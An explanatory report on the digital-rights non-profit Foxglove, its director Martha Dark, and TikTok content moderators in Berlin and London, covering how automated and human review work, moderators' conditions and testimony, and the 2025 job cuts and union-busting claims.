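# Martha Dark, Foxglove and TikTok's replacement of content moderators with AI

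## Foxglove, Martha Dark and how TikTok reviews videos

Foxglove is a British non-profit that brings legal cases and runs campaigns against large technology companies and governments. Martha Dark, one of its three founders, leads it with the lawyer Rosa Curling. Since 2022 Foxglove has worked with content moderators at the video app TikTok, who check what users post and remove what breaks the law or the platform's rules. It first helped them organise in Germany, and it now backs legal claims by people who lost their jobs at TikTok in London. TikTok has meanwhile handed more of the checking to software, including AI models. Moderators and their supporters argue that this makes the app less safe, which TikTok disputes.

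Cori Crider, a lawyer who had spent twelve years at the human rights charity Reprieve, founded Foxglove with Dark and Curling in 2019, according to Foxglove's profile *Cori Crider*. Dark had been head of operations at Reprieve and chief operating officer of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. Foxglove's *Martha Dark, Director* describes her job as directing the organisation's campaigns and daily running and supporting its casework and investigations. That profile and accounts from 2022 and 2023 give her title as "Director", but when Crider stepped back after five years, Foxglove announced that Dark and Curling would continue to lead it as co-executive directors. Foxglove's 2026 job advertisement, *Co-Executive Director (parental leave cover)*, offered a one-year contract from December 2026, so one of the two may now be on leave.

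Foxglove is a community interest company, a British legal form for organisations that exist to benefit the public. It works through litigation, campaigning and publicity, according to Foxglove's *Who We Are*, and its staff includes lawyers, technology experts and campaigners. In an early case, in 2020, Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged an algorithm that the Home Office used to sort visa applications, and the Home Office agreed to stop using it. Foxglove supports content moderators' demands for proper pay, safe conditions, psychological care and the right to form unions, according to its *Areas of Work*. It is not a union and cannot bargain with employers, so it works with unions that can. In March 2023 Foxglove, the German service workers' union ver.di and two other groups held a meeting of about forty moderators in Berlin, which Foxglove announced in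 *Moderators of the World Unite*. This work makes Foxglove a party to the disputes with TikTok, so its statements about them come from one side.

Foxglove developed its approach in Kenya, where it supported Daniel Motaung, a Facebook moderator who lost his job at the contractor Sama after he raised safety concerns and tried to start a union. According to Foxglove's *Our impact and success*, Sama's other Facebook moderators lost their jobs in 2023, and a Kenyan judge then ruled that Facebook's owner Meta, not Sama, was their "true employer". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025), a British non-profit newsroom, reported that Sama called the moderators' allegations "disappointing and inaccurate".

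### A video's path through review

TikTok's moderators belong to trust and safety, the department that writes and enforces the platform's rules. In a letter to a committee of British MPs, TikTok (2026) described it as an independent department whose head reports directly to the chief executive. The company's most detailed account of the review process is its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general and covering the second half of 2025. The report concerns the American service, but TikTok's page for users, *Our approach to content moderation*, gives the same sequence of steps. Both describe the process as TikTok designed it, which is not quite evidence of how well it works.

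When someone uploads a video, software checks it before other users can see it. Some models search the images for objects such as weapons or hate symbols. Others compare the sound with known clips, or check the title, description and hashtags for forbidden words and their variants. Other tools look for copies of material that TikTok has already removed. To find known images of child abuse, these tools compute a short code, called a hash, from the file and compare it with lists of hashes that bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation maintain. A match identifies the copy without anyone having to view it again. TikTok has also started to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for example to extract the factual claims from a video so that a moderator can check them faster.

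The check can end in three ways. If the software finds no violation, the video goes online without human review. If it identifies a violation with high confidence, it removes the video automatically, which TikTok says it reserves for the clearest cases, such as nudity or youth safety. If it finds a possible violation but its confidence is too low for automatic removal, it sends the video to a moderator.

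Systems of this kind usually give each video a score, and the company sets the threshold for automatic removal. A lower threshold catches more harmful videos without human help, but it also removes more harmless ones. Changing the threshold doesn't help with a harmful video that the software scores as innocent, because that video never enters the moderator's queue. Most removals now happen without human review. In the European Union, 94.1 percent did in the first half of 2026, according to TikTok disclosures reported by Social Media Today.

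Moderators therefore mostly see the videos that the software could not decide on. Suspicious items are already marked in the frames, and the moderator decides whether the video breaks a rule and either removes it or lets it go online. Moderators are supposed to take context into account. For example, Keenan (2021), then TikTok's head of trust and safety, wrote in *How our safety teams work to protect our community* that videos about eating disorders can do harm, but videos about recovery can help people. A system that only recognises the topic would treat the two alike. Specialised moderators handle misinformation and can consult a collection of claims that outside fact-checkers have already examined. Instead of removing a video, TikTok can also restrict it to older users or keep it out of the For You feed, the stream of recommended videos that most people see when they open the app.

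TikTok can review a video again after it has gone online. If the video gets many views, the software may send it to a moderator, on the reasoning that popular harmful videos do the most damage. Users can also report a video. TikTok uses technology to handle clear-cut reports and gives new or complicated ones to people.

When TikTok removes a video, it tells the person who posted it which rule the video broke. That person can appeal to moderators, who can restore the video. Appeals are the main way humans review automatic removals. They can correct the removal of a harmless video, but they don't catch harmful videos that stay up, because the people who posted those have no reason to complain. Finding those videos depends on reports, high view counts or later sweeps by the safety teams.

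TikTok and its contractors also check the moderators. Keenan wrote that staff analyse past decisions to find out why a violation was missed, and that the solution may be better software or more training for the moderators. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok workers sue employer over ‘union-busting’ firings* (2025) draws on interviews with 13 current and former moderators in Turkey. They worked for Telus Digital, a Canadian outsourcing company, which compared their decisions with those of a separate team and expected them to agree at least 94 percent of the time. This measures consistency, so the score stays high even if both teams misread the same piece of slang.

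A moderator in Colombia told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he had to get through 900 videos in a nine-hour shift that included two hours of breaks (*Behind TikTok’s boom*, 2022). That left him 28 seconds per video to watch it, judge it and choose the rule it broke.

### How moderators train the software

The Bureau explained in the same article that a moderator who marks a video for removal also records which policy it violates, and the platform can use these records to train its models. Broadly, engineers collect a large number of videos labelled by moderators and adjust a model until its output matches the labels. The model is then used to classify new uploads. Videos that the software referred to moderators because it could not classify them confidently are especially useful for training, since they show where it was least reliable. TikTok confirms in its California filing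 that human decisions provide feedback to the machine learning models. Safety staff also update the software more directly, by adding keywords and detection rules when a new kind of harmful content appears.

As a model improves on one type of video, fewer videos of that type need a human reviewer. TikTok reports that moderators removed 60 percent fewer videos for shocking and graphic content over the course of 2024, because software took on more of them. It presents this as a benefit to moderators, who see less distressing material, but the change also reduces the number of moderators it needs. The need falls less for videos that depend on slang, symbols and trends, because these change, and a model trained on last year's decisions will need new ones, preferably from people who understand what the new expressions mean.

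### Employees and contractors

According to the Bureau, TikTok had around 40,000 moderators and other safety workers worldwide in early 2025, thousands of whom worked for outside companies such as Telus. The rest were TikTok's own employees, including the moderators in Berlin and London at the centre of the later disputes. The two groups can do much the same work on very different employment terms.

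Pay is the most visible difference. In 2022 some moderators at Teleperformance, TikTok's contractor in Colombia, had a base salary equal to £235 a month, while moderators in Britain earned about £2,000. In 2025 the Telus moderators in Turkey earned between £400 and £738 a month, when the minimum wage there was £464. Part of the gap reflects local wages and prices, which are also why companies send the work there. Mental health support also differs. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *My two years reporting on Big Tech’s hidden scandal* (2025), which looks back on interviews with about 100 moderators and other safety workers, found that those who had good care whenever they needed it were generally direct employees in Britain and the United States. Telus moderators said they had to give up their breaks to see a psychologist. Telus replied that it offers unlimited wellness breaks.

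The cost of labour also affects how much a company automates. In 2022 the marketing chief of L1ght, a firm that sold AI for moderation, told the Bureau that no AI company could compete on cost alone with moderators earning $1.80 an hour, because analysing video took so much computing power. By April 2026 TikTok was saying that language models can make it possible to moderate with more precision, consistency and speed than people. A moderator in London can therefore lose work to software, to a cheaper moderator elsewhere, or to both. Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025) reported that TikTok's 2025 plan, which put more than 400 London jobs at risk, involved both more AI and fewer sites.

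The distinction is less clear for language skills. Contractors hire native speakers too, and the Telus staff in Turkey mainly reviewed videos in Turkish, Kurdish, Arabic and Azerbaijani. Difficulties arise when a company moves the review of one country's videos to another country, where the new staff may speak the language but not follow the local politics or current slang. In a report to the European Union that Euronews (2024) covered, TikTok itself described some problems on the platform as "highly localised" and said that they require deep knowledge of cultural nuances and terms.

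Most employment rights bind the employer, which for outsourced moderators is normally the contractor. Fifteen moderators in Turkey who say they lost their jobs for trying to unionise have sued Telus, not TikTok. Telus denies the accusation and says it dismissed them for misconduct, poor performance or staff reductions. Their union, Çağrı-İş, says it had signed up 60 percent of eligible workers, but Telus went to court to contest its right to represent them. Even a victory over a contractor may not last, because the platform can give the contract to someone else. After the lawsuits in Kenya, Meta moved its African moderation to Ghana, where the Bureau found conditions still worse. This is why the Kenyan ruling on the "true employer" mattered so much to Foxglove. For TikTok's direct employees in Berlin and London, there is little question of who the employer is, and they can make their demands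 to the company that owns the app.

### Works councils and union recognition

What workers can demand depends on national law, and Germany and Britain have quite different institutions. In Germany, employees in any workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council under the Works Constitution Act, as TikTok's Berlin staff did in 2022. The council represents everyone in the workplace except senior executives, whether or not they belong to a union, and the employer must deal with it. It has a say in the introduction of technology that can monitor performance, which includes much of the technology moderators use. The employer must also inform the council about plans to use AI and hear its views before each dismissal. A dismissal made without hearing the council has no legal effect.

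If a larger company plans to close a department, it must negotiate with the works council over whether and how to do so. The council cannot forbid the closure, but it can insist on a social plan, a binding agreement that typically includes severance pay. If the two sides fail to agree on a plan, an arbitration board will impose one. A works council may not call a strike. Only unions such as ver.di can do that, so a dispute at a German workplace often involves both a works council and a union.

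Britain has no close equivalent in common use, and employees there rely mainly on union recognition, in which an employer accepts that a union bargains for a defined group of workers. An employer can agree to this voluntarily, but if it refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order a ballot. Under the rules in force in 2025, the union needed a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40 percent of all workers in the group. Amazon workers in Coventry, whom Foxglove supported, lost their ballot in 2024 by 27 votes, according to Foxglove.

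A union that wins a recognition ballot gains the right to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, and the employer must consult it before making large numbers of people redundant. If there is no recognised union, the employer must instead consult representatives elected by the employees. If an employer dismisses someone mainly for joining a union or taking part in its activities, an employment tribunal must treat the dismissal as unfair, whether or not the employer recognises the union.

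## What moderators have testified in Berlin, the Bundestag and London

TikTok's Berlin staff needed two attempts to elect their works council. At the first, in 2021, they held votes on Zoom because of the pandemic. German law requires an in-person election, so TikTok went to court and stopped the vote. The staff then turned to ver.di for help. A press report from August 2022, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Germany*, described the second attempt as a success and cited ver.di as saying that TikTok had dropped its opposition. TikTok declined to comment.

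The council took office in October 2022. Foxglove's *Tech Workers Rising* reported that nine of its eleven members belonged to the union ver.di. It quoted the union as saying that poor pay and very stressful conditions had made the moderators especially dissatisfied. Dark told the Financial Times that the vote was "a huge milestone for tech workers". Foxglove had worked with ver.di to support the moderators and published a phone number that others in Germany could call. The council represents more than 400 people, according to *Andreas Hänisch*, a profile of the deputy chair by the Berlin conference re:publica, and pays particular attention to the conditions of in-house moderators.

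Foxglove and ver.di next brought together moderators from different companies. Around 50 of them met at ver.di's Berlin building on 9 and 10 March 2023, in a meeting co-hosted by Aspiration, an American non-profit, and Superrr Lab, a German digital policy organisation. The moderators compared TikTok with Meta, direct employment with outsourcing, and Berlin with other places. Foxglove's *Breaking the code of silence* reported that all of them described terrible pay, traumatising work and too little psychological support, and that they were angry about their employers' lack of respect. Many said they stayed in the job because they wanted to make the internet safer for their children and relatives.

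Julia Kloiber, a co-founder of Superrr Lab, wrote in *Putzkräfte der digitalen Plattformen* (2024) that many of the participants had come to Germany to study or work, and that for most this was their first job after university. Some could stay in the country only as long as they had the job, and they felt that their employers used this to pressure them.

The organisers had announced the summit as a way to build collective power and demand better conditions. Moderators content with the job had little reason to come, so the consensus among those who attended is weak evidence about conditions across the industry. The group wanted a formal agreement with the platforms and was prepared to sue if it did not get one, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. TikTok and Meta did not respond when the Financial Times asked them about it.

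### The manifesto

On 14 June 2023 the moderators presented a manifesto to the Bundestag, the German parliament. Foxglove's *Social media content moderators in Germany launch manifesto for change* reproduces the text with 70 names and says another 231 moderators signed anonymously. The signatories describe themselves as moderators of Facebook, TikTok and YouTube and of contractors such as Majorel, Telus and Accenture. The list does not show who worked where, so the number from TikTok is unknown, although Hänisch's name is on it. Cengiz Haksöz, a moderator who spoke in parliament that day, said Germany had 5,000 or more moderators. If he was right, at most about 6 percent of them signed.

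The manifesto lists eight demands. The first is that pay and benefits should reflect the cultural and language expertise the work requires. The moderators also want a hazard bonus of at least 35 percent of their annual salary, because they see toxic material every day and get nothing extra for it. Kloiber told the parliament that moderators earned €14.40 an hour, which would make the bonus about €5 an hour. The first demand also covers clear rules on leave, breaks, overtime and promotion.

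Companies should also take independent expert advice on protecting moderators' mental health and give each moderator access to an independent clinician at any hour. Haksöz's testimony helps explain the emphasis on independence. He said the "well-being coaches" at his workplace were former moderators who had no clinical training and reported to their own bosses.

The moderators want their employers to cancel all non-disclosure agreements immediately. They argue that no such agreement can legitimately stop them from raising concerns about their working conditions. Haksöz said his agreement barred him from naming Meta as the company whose posts he reviewed. German law prohibits employers from obstructing a works council, but the manifesto goes further and asks social media companies to actively encourage moderators to organise, bargain collectively and form works councils.

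The manifesto also demands that companies end outsourcing and, while bringing the work in-house, give contractors' staff equal pay and benefits. TikTok's moderators in Berlin already had direct contracts, but went on strike in 2025 when the company moved their work to AI and outside contractors. The manifesto calls on employers to scrap "oppressive and unreasonable surveillance and algorithmic management" as well. According to Kloiber's article, employers record every mouse movement and the time spent on each post, and often tie bonuses to measures they do not explain.

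The last demand, for equal pay and conditions across the world, would probably cost the companies most, given the pay gaps between countries.

### The Bundestag hearing

The Committee on Digital Affairs discussed moderators' working conditions in public the same day. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 40. Sitzung* (2023), the verbatim record, lists three invited speakers: Kloiber, Haksöz and, by video from South Africa, Daniel Motaung, whose case in Kenya Foxglove supported. Haksöz reviewed posts for Meta in Essen, working for the contractor Telus International, now Telus Digital. No TikTok moderator spoke, and nobody on the guest list represented TikTok, Meta or Telus.

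The committee heard about TikTok only from Kloiber, and much of what she said was favourable. She told the members that TikTok had 650 employees in Berlin, most of them moderators. Many had contracts with its parent company, ByteDance, and got free lunches and a chance of promotion, she said, while contractors paid moderators the same after five years as on their first day. TikTok also used contractors, whose moderators reported seeing far more violent material than the in-house staff. When a member asked whether the works council had improved conditions at TikTok, Kloiber explained how ver.di had helped with the election but named no improvement.

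She also asked the members to imagine watching the first and last 15 seconds of a video and judging it, 3,000 times a day. The watching alone would take 25 hours at normal speed. Moderators may play videos faster or skip parts of them, but the example is better evidence of time pressure than of what happens in an actual shift.

Haksöz said he had spent 4,000 hours over five years looking at brutal material, and that many of his colleagues had developed depression, insomnia or post-traumatic stress disorder. Turkish-speaking colleagues said "get well soon" to each other instead of goodbye at the end of the day. Management set a target for the number of reviews but paid no bonus for reaching it. It also monitored breaks, and anyone who took 30 minutes off had to make up the time after the shift. Exposure varied a lot between teams. Haksöz said moderators who checked private messages saw more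 violence and child abuse, while his own queue was "mostly cleaned up".

Motaung argued that these conditions make users less safe. His two weeks of training consisted of memorising the company's rules, and he said that people who have not learned to interpret rules will misapply them, even without cultural differences. He also argued that traumatised moderators without proper psychological support will do worse work and let harmful posts through. This is plausible, but neither he nor the other speakers presented data on how often bad conditions lead to missed violations.

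Members from several parties asked whether AI could do the work instead. Haksöz replied that some queues existed to train AI, but that it could not yet judge cultural differences. Kloiber said it practically did not work for video. They were describing the technology of mid-2023, before TikTok's current use of language models.

Kloiber recommended that the government commission an empirical study and push for better conditions for moderators when the EU enforced the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The committee took note of the discussion but adopted no measures.

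Telus soon put Haksöz on paid leave. Telus executive Marilyn Tyfting said the company had suspended him because he "did not honour their employment agreements", according to Reuters' *Content moderator in Germany put on leave after testifying over work conditions* (2023). She added that his allegations did not accurately reflect the business or the health resources it offered. Christoph Schmitz of ver.di called the suspension illegal and said it showed "a disregard for democracy". The union also called it union-busting, because Haksöz chaired the committee preparing a works council election in Essen. In an earlier version of the Reuters report, by Coulter and Ersen, Dark described the suspension as "outrageous bullying by a social media giant", although Haksöz worked for Telus, not Meta.

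Fourteen members of the Bundestag signed a petition in support of Haksöz. Telus nevertheless tried to dismiss him, and he won the first round in the labour court, as Kloiber reported. The Essen staff had meanwhile voted, and ver.di's candidates took 14 of the 18 seats, according to Foxglove's *German content moderators strike a blow against Facebook’s union-busting* (2023). Haksöz won one of them, which gave him special legal protection against dismissal. He later returned to work, according to ver.di.

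### Accounts from London

The most detailed testimony from TikTok's own moderators comes from London. *Unveiling* (Gebrekidan, 2026), a report for the research project Data Workers' Inquiry, draws on interviews with eleven current and former TikTok workers, whose names Gebrekidan changed. United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), the branch of the Communication Workers Union that was organising the London staff, supported the work. Gebrekidan dates her research to early August 2025, before TikTok announced the job cuts, but the published text also covers later events. Its figures need some caution because it contains careless errors, such as giving TikTok both 22 billion and 2.2 billion users.

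The interviewees said that TikTok first expected them to review 1,000 videos a day and later 172 an hour, or about one every 21 seconds. They had to watch each video in full, usually at double speed. About 3 percent of the videos could be graphic, or 30 a day under the original target. TikTok also expected more than 90 percent accuracy. Moderators who fell below that three times in a row went onto a performance improvement plan, which one moderator, "Julius", called a way of letting people go.

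Gebrekidan put their pay at £23,000 to £25,000 a year, which fits the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's 2022 figure for British moderators. That is below the London Living Wage, a voluntary standard based on the cost of living, which Gebrekidan gives as £28,860.

The "utilisation rate" is roughly the share of the shift in which the system registers a moderator as working. Gebrekidan's interviewees said that meetings, wellness sessions and toilet visits lowered it, which discouraged moderators from using the support that TikTok offered. Foxglove's *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London* describes software that penalises moderators if they don't move the mouse or touch the screen for a fixed time, whatever the video shows. A moderator who needs to watch a long video closely may therefore look idle. Foxglove also says that moderators often have as little as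 six seconds for a decision, and that some report headaches, vertigo and memory loss. The six-second figure is compatible with an average of 21 seconds if many videos are easy. Foxglove made these statements while supporting a legal claim against TikTok, and published no measurements.

The Berlin city government warned that using protective measures during working hours can affect performance figures, and suggested generous breaks as a remedy. It was replying to a set of parliamentary questions about moderators, *Sicher gegen Hass und Hetze II* (Wapler, 2026). Its answer was not about TikTok in particular.

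Some of the London accounts also describe how mistakes could arise. "Khalid", an early recruit for his language, said that before TikTok hired native speakers, Portuguese moderators had used translation tools to review videos in languages they barely knew. TikTok later moved the work on his language to contractors, many of them in Portugal, and reassigned him to live videos in English.

Others said that their work had become harsher. TikTok had previously sent the most graphic videos first to contractors' staff in places such as Nairobi, and London received what was left. According to Gebrekidan, the company ended this system, so London moderators saw more graphic material without extra pay or support. TikTok's figures show that moderators removed fewer graphic videos worldwide in 2024, but the London office could still have received more of them. But "Amir", who moved from moderation to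 a team that reports child abuse and other dangers to the authorities, said that his new job gave him a sense of purpose.

Neither Gebrekidan's report nor Foxglove's press release includes a reply from TikTok to the complaints about targets and monitoring. According to Gebrekidan, TikTok's London press team says the trauma suffered by human moderators is a major reason to rely on AI. She considers this a cover for moving the work to cheaper countries, though both explanations could be true.

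### How representative the witnesses are

The witnesses in Germany came forward through unions and campaigners, and a union supported the London interviews. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism provides a partial check, because its reporters separately interviewed 13 TikTok moderators at Telus in Turkey. Almost all said the work had affected them, and several reported depression, stress or trouble sleeping. Similar accounts from several countries and employers are good evidence that these harms occur, but not of how common they are, since people with complaints are also more likely to talk to a journalist.

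Fear may keep other moderators with complaints from testifying. Kloiber told the Bundestag that some moderators at the summit were so intimidated that ver.di first had to explain their right to organise. Non-disclosure agreements, temporary contracts and residence permits make it riskier to speak. The witnesses could therefore be worse off than the average moderator or more secure, so the direction of the bias is hard to know.

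Moderators also can't easily measure errors. They can explain how rushing led them to misjudge a video, but they don't see the videos that software let through without review, and they rarely learn what happened after a decision. Measuring an error rate would require a random sample of videos and a careful second review of each.

The Berlin government told Wapler that it keeps no systematic record of workplaces where people moderate content, although its inspectors can demand an employer's assessment of psychological risks. In July 2026, Zerr, Meiser and colleagues (2026), from the left-wing party Die Linke, asked the federal government in *Arbeitsbedingungen und psychischer Gesundheitsschutz von Datenarbeiterinnen und Datenarbeitern* how many people do such work in Germany, how it affects their health, and what the government knows about the link between working conditions and the quality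 of moderation. They also asked whether it planned an empirical study, which Kloiber had recommended three years earlier.

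## The 2025 job cuts and the legal claims against TikTok

In the summer of 2025 TikTok began cutting the jobs of its own moderators in Berlin and London, where unions had been organising its staff. The company said it was reorganising moderation worldwide and relying more on AI. In London the news came a week before a union ballot, and former employees have since brought two legal claims.

### The Berlin strikes

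TikTok planned to cut about 150 of its roughly 400 jobs in Berlin and pass the trust and safety work to AI and outside contractors. Members of the ver.di union first went on strike on 23 July 2025, and another strike followed in September.

The union demanded severance pay and longer notice periods for those who would lose their jobs. German unions can strike only for things that a collective agreement can regulate, and it is legally doubtful whether they may strike to keep a department open. But the Federal Labour Court ruled in 2007 that a union may strike for severance pay even while a works council is negotiating a social plan.

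The strikes did not stop the cuts. Nation.Cymru reported that by mid-November TikTok had been laying off trust and safety staff in Berlin. It is unclear whether the strikers got better terms than a social plan alone would have given them.

ver.di led the dispute, and there is no sign that Foxglove took part in the strikes or the negotiations.

### From the 2024 cuts to the London closure

TikTok had already cut moderation jobs in London the year before. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024) reported that October that at least 125 people were at risk of redundancy. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) estimated that TikTok had about 500 trust and safety staff in Britain. In a quick survey by the union, 125 of the 127 people who replied said TikTok had told them their jobs were at risk, so the real number may have been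 higher.

TikTok told staff in an email that the cuts would let it use more technology for "greater accuracy, consistency, and scalability". It also planned to work more closely with outside contractors. About 500 employees in Malaysia, most of them moderators, lost their jobs in the same round.

TikTok was therefore giving much the same reasons for cutting moderators ten months before the London ballot, which makes it less likely that the company invented them in August 2025. But the CWU already represented 200 TikTok workers in 2024 and was trying to organise hundreds more, so the earlier cuts don't show what TikTok would have done without a union.

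In June 2025 TikTok announced that its British workforce would grow to 3,000 that year, with more than 500 new jobs. Adam Presser, who ran both its British business and its global trust and safety operations, spoke of the company's "deep commitment to safety". Foxglove's head of legal, Stella Caram, later said TikTok had promised to hire "hundreds more content moderators". The jobs aren't described in the passages Foxglove quotes from the announcement, so TikTok could have meant to add staff elsewhere in the business while it cut moderators.

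On 22 August TikTok told its London trust and safety staff that their jobs were at risk. The recognition ballot for UTAW, the CWU's technology branch, was due on 29 August. According to Foxglove, TikTok said the restructuring would end all content moderation in London.

More than 400 jobs were at risk, though not all of them involved reviewing videos. Quinn's *Campaigners Demand TikTok "Comes Clean" Over AI Job Cuts* describes a letter in which TikTok said about a third were in a team that handled data for AI, including labelling. A TikTok executive later told MPs that technical development had overtaken the labelling work.

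Only part of the work went to software, and TikTok said it would also use outside companies. Channel 103, a Jersey radio station, carried a Sky News report that agency workers abroad would replace some of the London moderators. Wootton-Cane described screenshots of internal advertisements for moderators in Morocco, posted after the London announcement, in *Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out*. TikTok replied that it still had trust and safety roles in various locations.

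These reports make it misleading to say simply that AI replaced the London moderators. They weaken TikTok's legal defence less, because a redundancy is genuine under British law if the employer needs fewer people to do a certain kind of work at a certain place, even if it hires others to do the same work abroad.

### TikTok's answers to MPs

On 13 October the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, sent an open letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The TUC's *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok* reproduces the letter. The signatories included Ian Russell of the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, and Arturo Bejar, who had exposed safety problems at Meta. They asked TikTok to reverse the cuts. They also wanted the committee to investigate and to consider laws to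 prevent companies from moving moderators' jobs abroad or giving them to AI.

The letter called the cuts "union-busting" and said there was "no proper business case" for them, because TikTok's revenue in Britain and Europe had grown by 40 percent. That growth makes it harder to believe that TikTok needed to save money, but TikTok claimed that moderation would become faster and more effective, and a profitable company may make people redundant for that reason.

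Ali Law, TikTok's director of public policy for northern Europe, wrote to the committee on 20 October. He rejected the accusation of union-busting and said the plans were "solely designed to improve the speed and efficacy" of moderation. He said similar teams in Europe, the Middle East and Asia were also affected. Onwurah replied that the cuts appeared to contradict TikTok's recent statement to the committee that tens of thousands of safety professionals worked around the clock. She asked how many jobs would go, who or what would replace them, and whether TikTok had assessed the risks to users.

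In his reply of 7 November, Law wrote that the company's analysis showed AI would have a "positive impact on user safety". The committee complained that he had included neither the data nor the risk assessment behind this claim, and Onwurah said TikTok had "come up empty". A TikTok spokesperson said her criticism did not accurately reflect the facts and that the company would continue to use both AI and human moderators.

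Law appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 24 March 2026 and confirmed that TikTok had completed the cuts at the end of 2025. The committee's transcript, *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026), records that Daniel Zeichner, a Labour MP, asked him for evidence that moderation had improved. Law said that TikTok tests such changes before it makes them, and that it had given some of the data to Ofcom, the regulator that enforces Britain's online safety law. He did not give the committee the test results, so MPs and the public could not judge from his answers whether moderation had improved, though Ofcom may be able to.

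Zeichner also asked whether TikTok had misled the committee. In its letters the company had described the cuts as proposals, but Sky News had reported that redundancies were already taking place. Law denied any inconsistency. He said some employees had signed settlements by then, while others were still in consultation. Zeichner called this "a bit semantic".

Both descriptions could be accurate. An employer that plans 100 or more redundancies at one workplace must consult for at least 45 days before the first dismissal takes effect, and during that time it can offer people money to leave. But if many had already accepted, MPs who read the word "proposals" could easily have thought the decision was more open than it was.

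### What the workers and TikTok must prove

The former employees accuse TikTok of two wrongs. One is unlawful detriment, which is harm short of dismissal that an employer does to a worker for a reason the law forbids. Here the alleged reason is union activity, and the alleged harm includes putting people at risk of redundancy.

Automatic unfair dismissal concerns the loss of the job itself. In an ordinary unfair dismissal case, a tribunal asks whether the employer had a fair reason and acted reasonably. If the main reason was union membership or activity, the dismissal is unfair whether or not the employer acted reasonably, and the employee doesn't need the two years' service that ordinary claims required in 2025.

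Direct proof of motive is rare, so the law places much of the burden of proof on the employer. In a detriment claim, the worker must show the harm and some facts that suggest a union-related purpose. The employer must then show its main purpose. In a dismissal claim, people with at least two years' service must produce some evidence of a union-related reason, and the employer must prove the real reason. People with shorter service must prove the union-related reason themselves.

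TikTok therefore has to convince the tribunal that it acted mainly because it wanted to reorganise the work. It doesn't have to prove that its AI is better than its moderators, because an honest but mistaken belief in the software would still be a reason unrelated to the union.

The workers face a further difficulty because TikTok closed a whole operation instead of singling out a few activists. In *Carrington v Therm-A-Stor*, a Court of Appeal case from the early 1980s, an employer had dismissed twenty people in retaliation for a union's request for recognition. The court rejected their claims because the law then protected employees only from dismissal for what they had done as individuals, and the employer had been reacting to the union. In 1999 Parliament added protection for workers who support recognition or vote for it, but claimants may still need to connect their dismissal to something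 they did or planned to do themselves.

### The moderators' claim

The first case began with a letter to TikTok on behalf of two moderators. *TikTok faces legal action over moderator cuts* (Carroll, 2025) reported the letter on 19 December. Foxglove and UTAW supported the moderators, and the law firm Leigh Day represented them. The letter set out a possible claim and gave TikTok a month to respond.

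By 19 January 2026 Leigh Day's clients had gone to an employment tribunal. TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says there were three claimants. They were among roughly 400 people who lost their jobs. The others did not necessarily accept TikTok's reasons, since people who sign a settlement usually give up their right to sue.

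In their letter, the two moderators asked for declarations that TikTok had acted unlawfully, both when it put people at risk of redundancy and in any dismissals that followed. They also asked for their jobs back and compensation for lost pay. A tribunal can order an employer to reinstate someone, but it must consider whether this is practicable. That is doubtful if TikTok no longer moderates content in London. If an employer refuses, the tribunal can award more money but can't force the employer to take the person back.

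The timing is the moderators' most obvious evidence. TikTok announced the redundancies seven days before the ballot, and they covered the people who were due to vote. The CWU said it represented about 250 of those who lost their jobs, so it had a real chance of winning, and TikTok may therefore have had a motive to prevent the vote. Judging by that figure, a large minority of those dismissed were probably not in the union. This does not reveal TikTok's motive, because closing the operation would have cut non-members' jobs whether the aim was to meet a business need or to get rid of the union.

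Foxglove also relies on internal TikTok documents from May 2025. It says they show that the company planned to keep human moderation in London until at least the end of the year, and that some categories were too complex and numerous to leave to automated tools. Foxglove describes the documents in its press release but doesn't quote them.

As described, the documents are useful to the moderators but far from conclusive. They suggest that three months before the announcement, TikTok still thought it needed people in London for some of the work. But the date they give, "at least the end of 2025", is also when the cuts were completed, according to Law, so the documents may not contradict what happened. TikTok could also say that its plans changed over the summer, in which case the moderators would want to know when and why.

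TikTok called the claims "baseless". It said the cuts were "part of a wider global reorganisation" of trust and safety that used technological advances to protect users. Rosa Curling of Foxglove replied that TikTok puts union-busting first and its users' safety last.

The Berlin cuts support TikTok's account to some extent. Staff there were already on strike over them in July, a month before the London announcement, and Law told MPs that the changes also affected colleagues in south-east Asia. A ballot in London is unlikely to explain all of this, but it could explain why TikTok included London or why it made the announcement that week. A tribunal would learn most from dated internal records, such as minutes of the meeting where managers chose London and any messages between them about the ballot. If TikTok tested its plans in advance, as Law says, some of these records should be older than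 the announcement.

### The quality analysts' claim

Four other former employees brought a second case, reported on 2 February in *TikTok facing second union busting lawsuit in the UK* (Cloete, 2026). They had been content quality analysts, who trained outsourced moderators abroad, checked their decisions and still reviewed some videos themselves. The August ballot did not cover them, but according to Foxglove's *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months*, they openly supported it and were seeking recognition in their own team.

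Foxglove says that in September 2025 TikTok announced a new team of "AI Data Operations Specialists" to replace the analysts, and told all of them to apply. The job description was almost identical to the old one except for an "AI element", although the analysts already used TikTok's AI tools regularly. Foxglove says TikTok rejected every union member who applied and chose only non-members. In October TikTok announced that it would dismiss the 11 remaining analysts, all of them union members, and it confirmed this on 1 December.

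Foxglove does not give the numbers needed to judge how suspicious this is. Suppose 22 people applied for 11 places and half of them were union members. If TikTok had chosen at random, the chance of selecting only non-members would have been about 1 in 700,000. If 11 union members and one non-member had applied for a single place, the chance would have been 1 in 12. Employers do not choose at random, and TikTok may have had other grounds for its choices. But it would have to explain them, and interview scores and past appraisals would help a tribunal check the explanation.

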